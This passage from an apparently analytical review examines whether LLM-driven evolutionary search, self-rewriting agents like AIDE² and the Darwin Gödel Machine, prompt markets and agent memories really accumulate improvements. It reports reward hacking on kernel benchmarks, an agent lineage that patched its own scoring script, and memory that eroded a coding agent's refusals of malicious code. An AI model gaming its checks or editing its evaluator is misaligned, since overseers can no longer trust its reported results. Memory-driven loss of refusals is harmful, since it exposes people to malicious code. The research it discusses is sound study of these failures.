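The sequential method beat independent draws on four of the nine mathematical problems, lost on two and tied on three. This is at most a small advantage for retention. In the machine-learning competitions, the sequential method did better in seven and worse in three. Programs for these competitions have to handle many details of the data that the task description doesn't mention, and complete programs written in one go almost never ran, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let even the independent method debug its programs using the error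 messages. Each independent sample was therefore a short revision loop, but the independent method still matched AIDE in only two competitions.

On the optimisation heuristics, however, ShinkaEvolve did worse than independent sampling on eight of ten problems when limited to 50 programs. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that building strictly on earlier programs may have committed it to poor approaches too soon. Writing partial edits instead of whole programs may also have slowed it down.

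The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions complicates the conclusion that archives don't matter. Both simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres, and ShinkaEvolve found 402. Mathematicians already knew of one with 592, and AlphaEvolve found 593. All the $20 searches did badly, so the tie between the simple methods doesn't show whether independent draws could ever reach the record. This is also one of the two tasks on which AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

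Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger budgets. They cite later work on mathematical proofs, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple evolutionary method competed with AlphaEvolve. That method still built on earlier attempts, so its performance supports the view that elaborate archives are unnecessary but doesn't show whether retaining them is necessary.

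### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve's own code stays the same while it searches. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose stored variants are coding agents that edit their own code. The name refers to a theoretical machine that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark.

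The archive begins with one agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, a parent agent from the archive reads the records of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. High-scoring agents with few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance, so a mediocre agent can still become the ancestor of a good one.

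Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The score on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes to the agent included better editing tools, ways of managing long contexts, and peer review of its work.

Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two reduced versions, and it beat both. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, rather than the improved agents. The other had no archive, so each new agent built on the most recent one.

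Changes still accumulate in both versions. One keeps the editor the same, so it tests whether improved agents are better at editing. The other has no archive, but each agent still inherits its predecessor's code, so it tests whether having many possible parents helps. In the single-step control, the original agent would write 80 separate revisions of itself and keep the best.

### AIDE² and its seven improvements

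*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which the company Weco AI built around a descendant of the AIDE agent. AIDE² edits agents that do AI research tasks, such as training a model or improving another agent's prompts, and it always edits the best agent found so far.

In AIDE², an outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposes a rewrite of the current best agent. The rewritten agent then works on a set of tasks using the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, with a fixed budget for each task. It sees public scores as it works, but its final solutions are graded on private data. If its average private grade is higher than the current best agent's, it replaces that agent. The outer agent also reads the rejected rewrites and their grades, so failures can influence later proposals.

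In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The outer agent, which Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

One of the inherited changes shortened the agent's prompts. The starting agent, AIDE₀, put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, which sometimes grew too long for the model to read. By step 47 of the lineage, a short summary had replaced this history, and the final agent, AIDE₈₅, still used one. On two of the test benchmarks, its prompts were about a fiftieth as long as AIDE₀'s by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so where the budget was in dollars, part of the improvement came from running more attempts.

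The final agent, AIDE₈₅, also spread its attempts more widely than AIDE₀, which kept refining its highest-scoring program. AIDE₈₅ chose among five general strategies, such as a cautious revision or an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it revised the best program under a different strategy.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The figures after ± are standard errors:

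| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

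FML-Bench limited the number of attempts instead of their cost, so the gain there can't come from buying more of them.

Seven successive improvements sound like accumulation, but successive records also occur when nothing accumulates. In a series of independent draws from one distribution, draw number i has a 1/i chance of being the best so far. A hundred draws would therefore produce

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

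new records on average after the opening one, and seven or more about 11 per cent of the time. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The new benchmarks show that AIDE₈₅ is better than AIDE₀, but a single good rewrite could have produced that improvement too. The comparison between AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ is more informative. The last two accepted rewrites brought a clear gain on ALE-Bench, while the differences on the other three benchmarks are within about one standard error. Researchers could measure how much accumulation contributed by having the outer agent write 99 separate rewrites of AIDE₀ and comparing the best one with AIDE₈₅. Srikanth and colleagues didn't run that test.

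The improvements also work with other models because they are in the code. At $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE₈₅, while the far more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with AIDE₀. AIDE₀ did worse partly because its prompts outgrew the model's limit, which cut short 48 runs at this budget. On MLE-Bench, the new code made no clear difference to Fable 5.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They put AIDE₄₇ in the outer role for three runs of 50 steps, and Weco's own agent in the same role for another three. All six runs started by editing AIDE₄₇. The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 with Weco's agent, which is far too close to separate with three runs each. AIDE² found improvements, but this test gave no evidence that they sped up further improvement.

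### Inherited tricks and inherited luck

Later variants inherit whatever an archive keeps, including tricks that raise a score without improving the work. If one rewrite in 1,000 contains such a trick, and the trick always gets the top score, the winner after 99 rewrites has about a 9 per cent chance of containing it, the same as in best-of-99 sampling. In the next round, new independent draws start without the trick, but every descendant of a program with the trick starts with it in its code, and a later change can extend it. When the evaluator has the wrong target, as in Lo and Zhao's model, more searching only reaches that target sooner.

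AIDE² guards against this by selecting on private grades. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. A loop that used the public scores would have accepted such rewrites and built later agents on them, whether they had exploited those scores or scored well by chance.

Srikanth and colleagues checked for cheating on a kind of task that AIDE² hadn't used for selection. Agents had to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran over 2 per cent faster in isolation but, when used to train a real model, crashed or lost more than half its speed-up. By this measure, AIDE₀ cheated in 55 per cent of 38 cases, AIDE₄₇ in 39 per cent and AIDE₈₅ in 32 per cent.

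The inherited changes had therefore made this kind of failure rarer, although AIDE² never selected for that. One possible reason is a reminder in AIDE₈₅'s prompts that hidden data will decide the model's score, but nobody has established which rewrite was responsible. The measure also counts kernels that work badly outside the test without having exploited it. AIDE₈₅ leads Weco's own agent, whose rate was 39 per cent, by three cases out of 38.

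The lineage did acquire a change to its own evaluation. AIDE₈₅ contains a patch that stops one task's scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case fails. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair looks legitimate, but it could also have raised the agent's grade without improving its solutions. An archive could retain a harmful patch to the scorer in the same way.

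Useless code can also survive. AIDE₈₅ has a rule meant to avoid choosing programs with suspiciously lucky scores. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the new benchmarks, it never changed a choice, because it doesn't affect how the programs rank. The rule may have come along with a useful change, much as a neutral gene can spread alongside a useful one, which biologists call hitchhiking.

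If AIDE² accepts a worse agent because noise inflated its grade, all later rewrites start from that agent and have to beat the inflated grade. Some rejected rewrites trailed by only 0.004 to 0.007, which is within the usual variation between runs.

Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem when they searched for scaffolds, programs that combine several model calls to answer a question. They tested ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and independent sampling on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search evaluated its scaffolds on only 30 questions, three times each. Accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent when they tested the winning scaffolds on the next year's questions, compared with about 5 per cent for a majority vote among the model's answers. After ten repetitions, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 per cent chance of beating the one from independent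 sampling, and both did worse than the majority vote.

Their remedy is to test every scaffold briefly and then re-test the best fifth more thoroughly, at about half the cost of testing them all thoroughly. With this change and a ranking based on repeated runs instead of averages, independent sampling found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote among ten answers.

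## System prompts copied from successful agents

AIDE² kept a new version of an agent's code when it scored better on a set of tasks. A market can have a similar effect if agents that lose money disappear and people copy the ones that make money. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each request.

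### Two markets and a neutral run

Each run starts with 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their system prompts are 20 rewrites of the same two sentences, which tell the model that it works for an arithmetic service and must submit its answer through a tool. In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The model's thinking mode is off, so any working has to appear in the output.

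Agents start with 1,000 units of currency and earn 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the token market, wrong answers carry no penalty, but each output token costs 1. An agent leaves the market when its balance falls below zero. To replace it, the simulation picks one of the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round and has Sonnet rewrite that agent's prompt.

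The rewriting instruction calls for variation and allows changes to structure, framing and constraints, but it doesn't mention accuracy, cost or the market. The agents aren't given the payment rules, feedback or memory, so they can't plan for the market. The process is still cumulative by definition, because successful prompts become the starting points for later ones.

An agent breaks even at 80 per cent accuracy in the accuracy market and at 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The founding agents averaged about 37 per cent accuracy and 310 tokens, so in either market an average founder would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

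The neutral condition has no payments. Two random agents leave each round, and rewrites of randomly chosen prompts take their places. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
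| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

### Bias in the rewriting

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, about half as much as in the accuracy market. The rise is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 uncorrected). But ten runs can easily miss a real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out a bias in the rewriting. One plausible explanation for the rise is that a model asked to vary a very short prompt tends to add to it, and the additions encourage more careful work.

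Any such bias had more chances to affect prompts in the neutral condition, which replaced 48 agents per run, than in the accuracy market, which replaced about 19. The average prompt at the end of a neutral run was therefore about 3.4 rewrites away from the original, including the rewrite that produced its founder. In the accuracy market it was about two rewrites away, if the bankrupt agents and the parents were on average equally far from the original.

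The problems in round 25 also differed from those in round 1, so part of the rise in the neutral condition could come from easier problems. The three conditions can be compared in the final round because they all used the same problems. Compared with the neutral condition, accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower in the token market. The accuracy market's higher token use, 443 against 383, could be due to chance.

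Selection therefore explains the fall in token use and at least part of both changes in accuracy. In the token market, selection probably lowered accuracy by more than the fall from 37 to 10 per cent suggests, because the rewriting seems to have been raising it. The final accuracy was 57 percentage points below the neutral condition's.

Another model or another instruction could have a quite different bias. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter small programs for 300 steps and accepted every valid change. They counted the different structures in each chain of changes, ignoring substitutions such as "left" for "right". A conventional random mutation method produced about 143 structures, while the median chain in the main experiment, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, produced about ten.

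The wording of the instruction had a large effect. In 30 repeated chains with that model, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 structures, while a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Across seven models, the number ranged from one to 225. These chains used programs, not prompts, but anyone who changes the model or the rewriting instruction in a market experiment should rerun the neutral condition.

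### Why accuracy fell in the token market

The token market didn't penalise wrong answers, yet accuracy collapsed. Sonnet usually needs to write out its working to multiply five-digit numbers correctly, and the working uses tokens. Across the study's 1,751 prompts, the correlation between an agent's token use and its accuracy was 0.82, so token use accounts for about two thirds of the variance in accuracy.

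Biologists call traits that vary together in this way correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other. Suppose half of the founding prompts lead the model to write out its working, which takes 500 tokens and gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The other half lead it to guess, which takes 100 tokens and gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time. The population then averages 300 tokens and 37.5 per cent accuracy, close to the real starting values.

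In the token market, the agents that show their working lose 400 units a round and go bankrupt in the third round, while those that guess break even. If exact copies of the guessing agents replace the bankrupt ones, accuracy falls to 5 per cent. This happens without any new prompts, so a collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that changes have accumulated.

The correlation was 0.78 even in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create it. It comes from the model and the task, and a different set-up might not have it. If the agents had a calculator, they could probably give correct answers with few tokens, and penalizing token use would do much less damage.

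### What the lineages and prompts show

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from one founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, even though both conditions replaced about two agents per round. Chance would have removed a similar number of lineages in each, so selection must explain most of the difference. The accuracy market also lost more lineages than the neutral condition, even though it replaced fewer than half as many agents.

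But a founder's descendants can take over without improving on the founder. Exact copies of one very cheap prompt would have produced the same family tree. Finding out whether later changes helped would require testing founders and their descendants on the same new problems. This would be fairly easy, since Pilgrim and colleagues have published the prompts and the code.

Prompts from late in the accuracy market contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step", while those from late in the token market contained "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Sonnet wrote these phrases without being told which market they were for, and the market determined which of them spread.

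The token market was still changing when the runs ended. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent was losing 60 units a round, so bankruptcies would have continued.

### Would fresh prompts have done as well?

A person could have obtained the final behaviour with a prompt. Anybody could have written "You are a silent calculator" at the start, and telling a model to work step by step was already standard advice in 2023.

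The study has no best-of-n control, so nobody knows whether independent rewrites of the original prompt would have led to the same behaviour. The first-round average of 37 per cent doesn't help much, because it could come from 20 prompts that each succeed 37 per cent of the time or from a few excellent prompts among many poor ones. In the second case, picking the best first-round prompts might have been enough.

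A control should have the same budget as a market run. Each run collected 500 answers and used about 39 prompts in the accuracy market or 69 in the token market. To match a token-market run, a researcher would ask Sonnet for 69 rewrites of the original prompt, using the same rewriting instruction. Testing each on five problems takes 345 answers, and the researcher could use the remaining 155 to retest the best 14. The winner would be the prompt with the highest profit under the market's own rule. If answers differ greatly in length, the researcher should match the budgets in tokens instead.

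The winner and the most profitable agent from the market would then each answer about 100 new problems. Comparing the winner with the market's average would put the market at a disadvantage, because its average includes newcomers with untested prompts.

The control's prompts have to be generated independently, because prompts picked from an evolved pool already benefit from the evolution. *EvoFlux* (2026), which evolves sequences of tool calls, compared its search with random picks from the candidates the search had already produced. With 18 candidates and one small model, the scores were 3.94 and 3.91. *EvoFlux* notes that a true best-of-n test would need new, independent candidates.

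A batch of 69 fresh rewrites has a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one as good as the market's best prompt if one rewrite in 20 is that good, but only a 7 per cent chance if one in 1,000 is. The existing data could narrow down the rate, because the 600 founders in the 30 runs were all independent rewrites of the original. If none of them matches the market's best prompt, the rate is very probably below one in 200, and a batch of 69 would succeed less than 30 per cent of the time.

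Two further versions of the market would separate selection from inheritance:

| What replaces a bankrupt agent | What a result as good as the original market's would mean |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of a successful prompt | The founders already included prompts that were good enough |
| A fresh rewrite of the original prompt | Inheriting earlier changes wasn't necessary |

Until someone runs these controls, the experiment shows that a market can select prompts strongly, but not that it can build up a behaviour that fresh rewrites would rarely produce. In the accuracy market, the average final prompt was only about two rewrites removed from the original, which left little room for changes to accumulate.

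### Advice from surviving agents

An earlier experiment allowed more time for inheritance but had no neutral run. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone does well if all give generously, but each agent can gain by keeping its resources and relying on others to give. Donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, and a little about what earlier partners gave.

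After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six newcomers receive the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and are told to modify it into a strategy of their own. This continues for ten generations. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these know that the best half will survive, so they can plan for it.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models, all now old. Cooperation rose in only three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o, and in several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose and then collapsed.

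The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and the other two with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation can't develop if it starts below some level. That may be right, but with five runs, the three successful ones would have the three highest starting averages by chance one time in ten.

Strategies became more elaborate as agents passed them on. An early Claude strategy was to donate 40 per cent at first and then the average of recent donations, within limits. A tenth-generation strategy weighted those donations separately, reduced gifts to stingy partners and added small random adjustments. It also raised donations in the last 14 per cent of rounds, which had no effect because the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. AIDE² similarly kept a rule that never changed a choice.

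So the strategies accumulated changes, but it's less clear that selection caused the rise in cooperation. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. If each model tends to change advice in a particular direction, donations could rise or fall without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility. A neutral run could test it by showing newcomers the advice of six randomly chosen agents instead of the richest six.

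Later work has used much larger populations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users whose AI assistants play games about shared resources. Each user has one of three models and tells it to be selfish or collective. The models wrote their strategies in advance as Python programs, and the simulation draws from 512 of these programs for each combination of model and attitude.

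A user whose assistant earns π_i compares it with the assistant of a random peer, which earns π_j, and copies the peer's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(π_j − π_i))).

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a user with a payoff of 0 copies one with a payoff of 1 only 73 per cent of the time, and the reverse happens 27 per cent of the time. This modest preference still had large effects over 2,000 generations. With groups of 64 in each game, 81 to 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish assistants, and the population's total was only 4 to 23 per cent of the way from the worst possible to the best. With groups of four, it was 57 to 91 per cent of the way.

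No new strategy arose in those 2,000 generations, because each user who switched drew from the same fixed set. This is filtering, as defined here. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents also choose among preset strategies by imitating peers with higher payoffs. Such experiments show that selection alone can do harm by making an existing behaviour common.

### Prompts evolved on purpose

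Researchers also evolve prompts deliberately, selecting them by test scores instead of profits. *Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves both the task prompts and the instructions the model follows to alter them, but it evaluates prompts the same way throughout.

Two older papers compare repeated search with choosing from an initial set of prompts, and they reach different conclusions. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) tested six tasks. Further search helped slightly on those where the initial selection did worse than human-written prompts, and made little difference on the others. The paper concludes that repeated search helps most when good initial prompts are hard to generate.

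*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) found that repeated search clearly beat single-step selection on two tasks. At each step of the search, a model is given earlier instructions with their scores and asked for better ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the best of 50 instructions written in a single step was still the starting one, "Let's solve the problem", with 60.8 per cent accuracy on the test questions. Repeated search, with eight new instructions per step, reached 76.3 per cent at its fifth step. On a task about sports, single-step selection scored 80.0 per cent and repeated search 84.5 per cent.

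The repeated search therefore did better with a similar or smaller number of instructions. But its best instruction on GSM8K was "Let's do the math!", which anyone might have tried. Similar wordings can also score very differently, so a search can make big gains without building anything complicated. On GSM8K, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8 per cent, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4.

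Newer work mostly compares prompt optimisers with other optimisation methods. *GEPA* (2025), which has a model reflect on failures before it rewrites a prompt, reports beating a reinforcement learning method by 6 per cent on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. It also beat a leading prompt optimiser. *SEPO* (2026) gives competing optimisers the same number of evaluations. Neither comparison shows how well the best of many independent prompts would have done.

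Evolved prompts can also fit the test questions too closely. In one search reported in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026), the winning prompt scored 94.7 per cent on the questions used to choose it and 64.8 per cent on new ones. A separate search with a cheaper model produced the same three-stage structure: finding the constraints, applying a rule about exact repetition and checking the answer. This suggests that the models find the structure fairly easily.

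### Copying outside the laboratory

Real deployment has plenty of variation, since developers and users try many prompts. Copying can also be far more accurate than in these experiments, because software can exactly reproduce an agent's system prompt, settings and list of tools. It is still unclear how often people copy successful configurations, how much of each one they can see and how they judge success.

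Some copying happens inside one organisation, where developers have access to everything. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt for classifying medical text. The search tried 29 prompts in about three hours and scored them on 100 labelled examples. This is cumulative selection in ordinary use, but the search was short, and an early version of the scorer could skip the first token of a label.

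Copying between users is probably less precise. Willis and colleagues assume that users can tell a friend which model and general attitude they chose and how satisfied they are, but not which strategy the assistant follows, because they often can't see it. Someone who copies only the model and the attitude misses any detailed improvements the other person's agent had acquired. Pilgrim and colleagues assume that people drop agent prompts that do badly and copy those that do well. Neither study measured how people actually copy.

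Automaton, an open-source agent from Conway Research, comes closest to the simulated market. Conway Research describes it as self-improving and self-replicating, and says that an agent that can't pay for itself stops existing. COAI Research's *Position* treats the project as an early example of AI that supports itself financially. These descriptions of what the software is meant to do aren't evidence that such agents earn enough to survive, or that profitable ones leave more copies.

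The measure of success matters most. Nearly all providers charge for tokens, while customers often can't check answers or don't bother to. Suppose a market charges 1 unit per token, as the token market does, and also fines agents for errors that customers notice. An agent with the accuracy market's final averages gets 94 per cent of answers right and uses 443 tokens per answer. One with the token market's final averages gets 10 per cent right and uses 160 tokens. The more accurate agent costs 283 units more per answer and avoids 0.84 errors, so it does better only if the average fine per error, including errors nobody notices, is more than about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units, customers would have to notice just over two thirds of errors. If they noticed fewer, the market would favour the less accurate agent.

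## Memories, skills and messages that agents write and later read

The agents in the arithmetic market had no memory, so new prompts appeared only when the simulation replaced a bankrupt agent. An agent with fixed weights can change over time, even without competitors, if it writes notes during one task and reads them during the next. These notes may be full records of past attempts, rules of thumb, or "skills", which are files of instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular kind of job.

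### Storing notes and building on them

Suppose an agent books flights. On Monday a booking fails because the airline's website requires the day before the month in dates, and the agent writes a note about it. On Tuesday the agent reads the note and gets to the payment page, where the site drops the seat reservation. The note made Tuesday's progress more likely, as a line in the system prompt would have done, but if the agent can't add anything new to its memory, every later booking starts from that same note.

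The process can be cumulative if the agent can also keep a note about the payment page. The agent was unlikely to write that note before it had Monday's note, because no booking had reached the payment page. This is Neander's two-gene case with notes in place of mutations. The process includes selection if the agent or its developer keeps the notes that work and discards the rest. An agent that keeps every note is retaining them without selection, as in the chains of retold texts.

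Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how such a chain can pass on a mistake. The agent reads a stored rule, acts on it and records what it did. Later it writes new rules from its records, and these can repeat the old mistake. Deleting the old rule may not help, because the records still contain the actions it led to. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, to distinguish it from an agent reading the same bad rule again.

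### Copied answers and copied errors

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared four ways of managing a memory of past answers. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini, an old model. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, reading up to four similar cases before each. The figures are success rates:

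| What enters the memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The memory in the top row is only storage. Keeping every attempt did worse than this memory on all three tasks, though only very slightly worse on network attacks. Selecting which attempts to keep improved the results, and a better selector improved them more. But the best selector had the answer key, which stood in for a careful human reviewer, and an agent at work rarely has one.

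Xiong and colleagues also found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. Accumulation requires offspring to resemble their parents in this way, but the agent copies mistakes as readily as correct answers. To measure the effect of mistakes, the researchers reran the driving task with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The agent that kept every attempt fell steadily further behind this error-free version. The agent with the strictest selection started behind it but had slightly overtaken it after about 2,000 tasks.

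The widening gap alone doesn't show that errors caused more errors. The memory started with 180 correct cases, and the share of wrong cases would have risen anyway as the agent's own attempts gradually outnumbered them.

A simple model separates these effects. Suppose the agent fails with probability a after reading a correct case and a + b after reading a wrong one. If it keeps every attempt, and the cases it reads are a fair sample of its memory, its long-run failure rate x must satisfy

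x = a + bx, which gives x = a/(1 − b).

With a at 30 per cent and b at 40 percentage points, copying raises the agent's failure rate, but the rate levels off at 50 per cent. If a filter keeps out 90 per cent of the failures, the rate levels off at about 32 per cent, close to what a perfect memory would give.

Selection can also act on entries after the agent has used them. Xiong and colleagues deleted cases that had been used several times with poor results. When they judged results against the answer key and also deleted rarely used cases, accuracy on hospital records rose from 38.9 to 42.9 per cent, while the memory shrank from 1,012 cases to 248. When a language model judged the results instead, deleting poorly performing cases lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, because the model's mistakes caused good cases to be deleted.

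### Rules that agents write for themselves

A stored answer covers one task, while a rule can apply to many, so a good rule is worth more and a bad one does more damage. Wang and colleagues compared raw records with rules over ten rounds of practice and memory updates, using three open models on three text-based benchmarks: household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. After each round they froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't practised. These are the final success rates, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

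| What the agent keeps between tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Records of its attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules it has written from those records | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records, with new guidance written for some tasks and then discarded | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory beat no memory on average, but adding rules to the records made the agent perform worse. In Wang and colleagues' proposed method (last row), the agent writes guidance only when similar tasks suggest it will help. The method still counts as cumulative because the records of attempts made with the guidance stay in memory and shape later guidance.

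The clearest evidence against keeping rules comes from a comparison of two versions of an agent. Both wrote and used guidance, but only one stored it for later tasks. Storing it lowered the success rate in all four combinations tested. The drop was 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-Next on household chores, but 28 points for Llama 4 Scout, which fell to 26.7 per cent. Llama's success rate with no memory was 29.3 per cent.

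That comparison shows that storing the guidance did harm, but not that the errors reproduced. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues traced which stored rules the agent had been reading when it produced the records behind each new rule. They flagged a rule as bad if success was at least five points lower in tests that retrieved it than in tests that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than rules without one, and in one setting the gap was 55 points.

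This pattern could also arise without inheritance. An agent facing hard tasks reads rules about hard tasks, fails more often because the tasks are hard, and then writes more such rules from the resulting records. All of those rules would look bad even if no mistake had passed from one to the next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say their audit is only descriptive. A firmer test would plant a recognisable mistake in one rule, delete the rule after a few tasks, and count how often the mistake reappeared in new rules, compared with runs where it was never planted.

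They did plant mistakes in a different experiment, but with a frozen library. Another model wrote one correct and one wrong skill for each job. On 30 tasks, the agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time with the correct skills, 23 per cent with none and 20 per cent with the wrong ones. The last two figures differ by about one task, so the evidence that correct skills help is stronger than the evidence that wrong ones hurt.

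None of these comparisons includes repeated fresh attempts without memory on the same budget, so they don't show whether the agent solved new kinds of task or only became more reliable on tasks it already solved sometimes. Wang and colleagues report the number of model calls per test task, which leaves out the calls made during the ten rounds of practice.

### Whether self-written skills help

A skill is usually longer and more detailed than a rule, and people can write it as well as agents. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested skills on a broad range of tasks with 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Skills that people had selected helped in all 18. On three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills before starting and then worked with only those. The changes are in percentage points, compared with having no skills:

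| Agent | Self-written skills |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 |

The human-selected skills added between 18.2 and 24.8 points on the same three. But the agents wrote their skills in advance and didn't revise them in light of results, so no selection took place. When an agent read its skill, it got back only what it had believed before starting the task.

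*Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly revises a skill, and tests the method on the same benchmark. Agents passed 60.7 per cent of the tests with the revised skills, 56.4 per cent with human-selected skills, 45.5 per cent with no skills and 42.9 per cent with skills they wrote without this process. The method starts from a generic skill, so the revisions must have added the specific knowledge in the final version.

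Repeated revision therefore seems to turn self-written skills from a handicap into an advantage. But these figures don't show that each revision had to build on the last. Showing that would take a control that selects the best of n independently written skills.

Even a good skill in a growing library can't improve an agent's later work unless the agent finds and reads it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that success on SkillsBench tasks dropped substantially when agents had to decide whether to load the human-selected skills, and when they had to find them among irrelevant ones. In the most realistic conditions, the agent searched a collection of 34,000 skills.

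### Memory and refusals

An agent's memory may also change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds repairing software and summarising its strategies. They then put those strategies in the agent's context and asked it to write malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

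Nobody had selected for fewer refusals. Advice about completing programming tasks may just make a model more likely to complete the next task. If so, a page of programming advice from a textbook would have a similar effect, and the agent's three rounds of experience wouldn't matter. Testing the agent after each round, and once with advice of the same length that it hadn't written, would show whether the effect built up over the rounds. Adding a sentence that told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, brought refusals back up to 66.9 per cent, which suggests that part of the problem is how strongly text labelled as experience influences the model.

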